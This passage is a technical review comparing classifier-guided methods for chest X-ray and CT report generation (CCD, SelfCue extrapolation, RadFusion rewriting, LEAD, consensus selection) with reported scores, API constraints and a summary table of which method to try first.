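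CCD with MAIRA-2 at α = 1 is close to this method. It beat unguided decoding on all nine scores, but the token bias was still active. *SelfCue* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison on chest CT. It trained a small classifier to detect 18 abnormalities from features inside the report-writing system, and fine-tuned the report model on prompts that list abnormalities. It then compared using the prompt alone with using the same prompt and extrapolating away from the model's prediction without the list. The strength setting corresponds to w = 2. The scores are F1, averaged over the 18 abnormalities.

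| Image encoder and language model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Prompt plus extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLIPRI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.395 | 0.430 | 0.481 |
| ViSD and CT-CLIP, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.408 | 0.449 | 0.487 |
| COLIPRI, MedGemma-27B | 0.348 | 0.438 | 0.481 |

Extrapolation added 0.04 to 0.05 to what the prompt achieved, mostly by reducing omissions. In the first setup, recall rose from 0.365 to 0.452, while precision fell from 0.590 to 0.577. The reports' AUC also rose in all three setups, so the model wasn't just naming more findings for every patient. But GREEN, a score based on a language model's judgment of the whole report, did not improve in any setup and fell from 0.472 to 0.456 with MedGemma.

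This is decent evidence that changing probabilities can improve on a prompt alone, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Liang and colleagues chose the extrapolation strength and the label threshold on the same validation set they used for these results. The prompt-only run used the same threshold, 0.75, and a lower one might have recovered some of the missing recall without extrapolation.

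Their model had also been trained on prompts like these. An unmodified general-purpose model might ignore the list or copy it without checking the image. Shuffling the labels between patients and counting how many of the false findings enter the reports would help show which it does. If nearly all of them do, the model's own reading of the image has little effect on those findings.

### Rewriting the finished report

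*RadFusion* (Jin, Codella and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier to determine which diagnoses the report states. One model describes the X-ray by answering questions about it, and the classifier scores each disease. A language model then rewrites the report so that its diagnoses match the classifier's results at a chosen threshold, while keeping to the first model's descriptions. The rewriting step needs only text and adds at least one language-model call per report.

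The threshold serves the same purpose as the guidance weight, but it directly sets the balance between sensitivity (the share of real findings reported) and specificity (the share of absent findings correctly left out). Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an effusion. A threshold that gives 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity results in 5 missed effusions and 270 false alarms, which might suit emergency triage. One that gives 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity results in 30 missed effusions and 27 false alarms, which might suit a confirmatory reading.

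CCD's β can't be interpreted this way because increasing it strengthens both upward and downward pushes, so sensitivity and specificity can rise or fall together. Adding the same constant to every label's log-odds would shift the balance between them more directly, but the result would still depend on the base model's probabilities and would need to be measured.

On MIMIC-CXR, Jin and colleagues varied the threshold, converted the rewritten reports back into labels, and recovered the classifier's sensitivity-specificity curve. Compared with uncontrolled generation, sensitivity was 6.9% higher at the same specificity, and specificity was 20.7% higher at the same sensitivity. Because the reports follow the classifier's curve, these gains largely reflect how much better the classifier was than the report generator, and a classifier weaker than the generator would make the reports worse.

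Following the classifier this closely also discards the correct judgments that only the base model makes, which were 120 of 1,000 in the earlier example with independent errors. A rewrite may lack details. If the classifier detects an effusion that the first model denied, the original description gives no size or side to include in the new sentence.

A more cautious use of the scores is to flag disagreements with the report and leave the correction to a radiologist. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* describes RAD-LINTER, a small language model trained on 1,816 examples to compare a report with classifier scores. In a controlled test, it correctly judged whether the two agreed in 98.5% of pairs, compared with 80.5% for a set of rules. The test did not measure how often its flags are right about the patient, and radiologists have yet to judge flags raised on an image and its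 own report.

### Training the model to use the classifier

*LEAD* builds small classifiers for 14 findings into the base model, Qwen3-VL. The classifiers take features from the model's vision encoder. *LEAD* weights each classifier's internal features by its predicted probability and combines them into one vector. A trained gate at every layer of the language model controls how much of that vector enters the model's internal state, so the effect can differ from word to word.

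The paper compares several ways to use these classifiers with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on 11,562 test cases from CheXpert Plus. The F1 is an average over the 14 labels. In the prompt version, the model received the positive labels as text during both training and testing.

| Use of the classifiers | ROUGE-L | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Extra training task only | 0.265 | 0.275 |
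| Labels in the prompt | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| Features added at every layer, without gates | 0.270 | 0.279 |
| One shared version of the features, with gates | 0.265 | 0.281 |
| A separate version for each layer, with gates (LEAD) | 0.275 | 0.346 |

The prompt gave most of the gain in ROUGE-L but less than a quarter of the gain in F1. It also beat the simpler ways of adding features, so access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better result than a sentence in the prompt.

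The advantage of the full method may depend on model size. LEAD raised F1 by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter model, but by 0.012 with 4 billion parameters and 0.006 with 2 billion. On MIMIC-CXR, the gain with the largest model was 0.042. The jump at 8 billion parameters is a reason to repeat the training with different random seeds before relying on the result.

LEAD requires access to the model's weights and a set of X-rays with reports. The team trained for six epochs on two graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each. The gates replace the guidance weight, so a user has no setting to adjust after training. Using a different classifier would require more training. A trained model can still be adjustable. For example, *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses reward-based training to provide control over precision and recall.

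Training can also remove the extra computation that guidance requires during generation. Liang and colleagues used extrapolation to generate reports for their training scans, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on those reports, without the label list. The copy needs neither the classifier nor a second prediction, and it kept 66–93% of the gain from extrapolation, with F1 scores of 0.462, 0.460 and 0.472 in the three setups.

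The copy wrote reports for 1,564 scans in 71 seconds, while extrapolation took 6.3 hours. Extrapolation makes two predictions per token, but that accounts for only about a factor of two. Most of the difference arose because the copy could use standard software that processes many reports together. Extrapolation's two-branch decoding did not fit that software, so it wrote one report at a time.

### Writing several reports and choosing one

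Clinical Consensus Selection (CCS) uses extra computation without a classifier. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight reports per X-ray, measured the similarity of every pair, and kept the report most similar to the others on average. This method needs only the finished texts. When the reports were generated in parallel, four candidates took about 1.4 times as long as a single report, eight took about 2.0 times as long, and sixteen about 3.0 times. Four candidates therefore take about as long as CCD.

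For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MIMIC-CXR, using the selection rule to pick one of eight sampled reports raised RadGraph-F1 from 19.89 to 21.34 and CheXbert-F1 on the five common findings from 50.41 to 53.70, compared with sampling a single report. Picking one of the eight at random gave 20.05 and 50.26, so the gain came from the selection rule.

To measure similarity, the team used a multimodal model they had adapted to X-rays and reports. They call it "image-grounded", but at the selection stage it compares only the texts, without the patient's X-ray. Ordinary BERTScore worked about as well, with a RadGraph-F1 of 22.84 and a five-finding score of 53.12, so a user can try this method without training a special model.

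CCS and CCD seem to help different base models. These are CheXbert-F1 scores on the five common findings in MIMIC-CXR:

| Base model | Greedy decoding → CCD | One sample → CCS |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 25.78 → 42.30 | 24.92 → 25.46 |
| Libra | 59.46 → 60.02 | 57.85 → 59.88 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 58.21 → 58.22 | 57.06 → 60.14 |

The two columns come from separate papers with different starting points, so small differences between them mean little. But the overall pattern makes sense, because LLaVA-Med's samples probably leave out mostly the same things, so choosing among them gains little, and the classifier has little to add to LLaVA-Rad's reports.

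Consensus can't correct an error that most of the samples share. If six of eight reports omit an effusion, the chosen one probably will too. A classifier could address this by scoring how well each report y fits the image:

$$\text{score}(y) = \text{consensus}(y) + \frac{w}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[a_k \log s_k + (1-a_k)\log(1-s_k)\right]$$

Here K is the number of labels, $s_k$ is the calibrated score for finding k, and $a_k$ is 1 if the report asserts the finding and 0 otherwise. At w = 0, the formula reduces to CCS, and a larger w gives the classifier more influence. If the effusion score is 0.9, the effusion term is −0.11 for a report that asserts effusion and −2.30 for one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.

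The number of samples limits what any such rule can do. If the base model mentions the effusion in 20% of its samples, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight independent reports will include it. If it does so in only 2%, the chance falls to 15%. Unlike selection, which needs a sample that already includes the word, guidance can raise the word's probability directly.

### What commercial interfaces allow

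Anyone who runs an open-weight model has the full set of logits that guidance needs, but commercial interfaces return much less. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, that interface returns at most 20 log-probabilities per position. Mixing two prompts from these would take a separate request for each prompt at every token, plus a way to continue from an unfinished report.

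Even this partial access depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Where they can, guidance is worth using only if the guided version without reasoning outperforms a prompted version with reasoning, which may read the image better.

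Token biases need less access to the model because the software can set them before generation starts, without reading log-probabilities. OpenAI's interface accepts a value from −100 to 100 for each token and adds it to the logit. Combining these biases with the anchor prompt would reproduce CCD at α = 1. Each label's bias would stay between −1.15 and 1.15 at the default settings.

OpenAI's help page on token biases gives an example of the synonym problem, in which discouraging "pot" may lead the model to write "saucepan". The page also suggests lowering the bias if a promoted word appears too often. Its example uses a bias of 5, which multiplies the odds by 148, whereas CCD multiplies them by at most 3.16.

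The help page limits the feature to "supported" models, and the GPT-6 guide doesn't specify which of its models qualify. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on its cloud service lists both log-probabilities and token biases as unsupported for reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini. A quick test is to set the bias on a common word's tokens to −100 and check whether the request succeeds and the word disappears. Developers using other providers need to check whether their exact model supports both features.

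Prompting, rewriting and selection avoid these restrictions. Selection may still need a separate request for each report, because OpenAI's newer models reject the setting for generating several answers at once.

### Which method to try first

No study compares CCD, RadFusion, LEAD and CCS using the same base model and test images. The closest evidence is LEAD's comparison with prompting and the CT comparison of prompting, extrapolation and fine-tuning, but neither includes rewriting or selection. Ranking the methods by their published scores would be unreliable because the papers use different base models, labeling software and ways of averaging F1.

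Putting the classifier's labels in the prompt is a sensible first method to try because it works with almost any model and provides a baseline for the others. Guidance is worth the extra complexity only if it outperforms this baseline with the same labels and threshold. CCS with four reports is a useful second comparison because it takes about as long as CCD.

| Situation | Method to try | Access needed | Added cost | Main setting |
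|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, first attempt | Labels in the prompt | Text | Longer prompt | Score needed to list a label |
| Required sensitivity or specificity, with a well-tested classifier | Rewriting (RadFusion) | Text | At least one more model call | Classifier threshold |
| Prompting leaves errors that the classifier could correct | Guidance (CCD) | Logits | About 1.45 times the running time | α, β and γ |
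| Many reports to write, with data and hardware for training | Built-in classifier (LEAD) | Model weights | Training | None after training |
| Good base model whose reports vary between samples | Selection (CCS) | Text | About twice the running time for eight reports | Number of reports |
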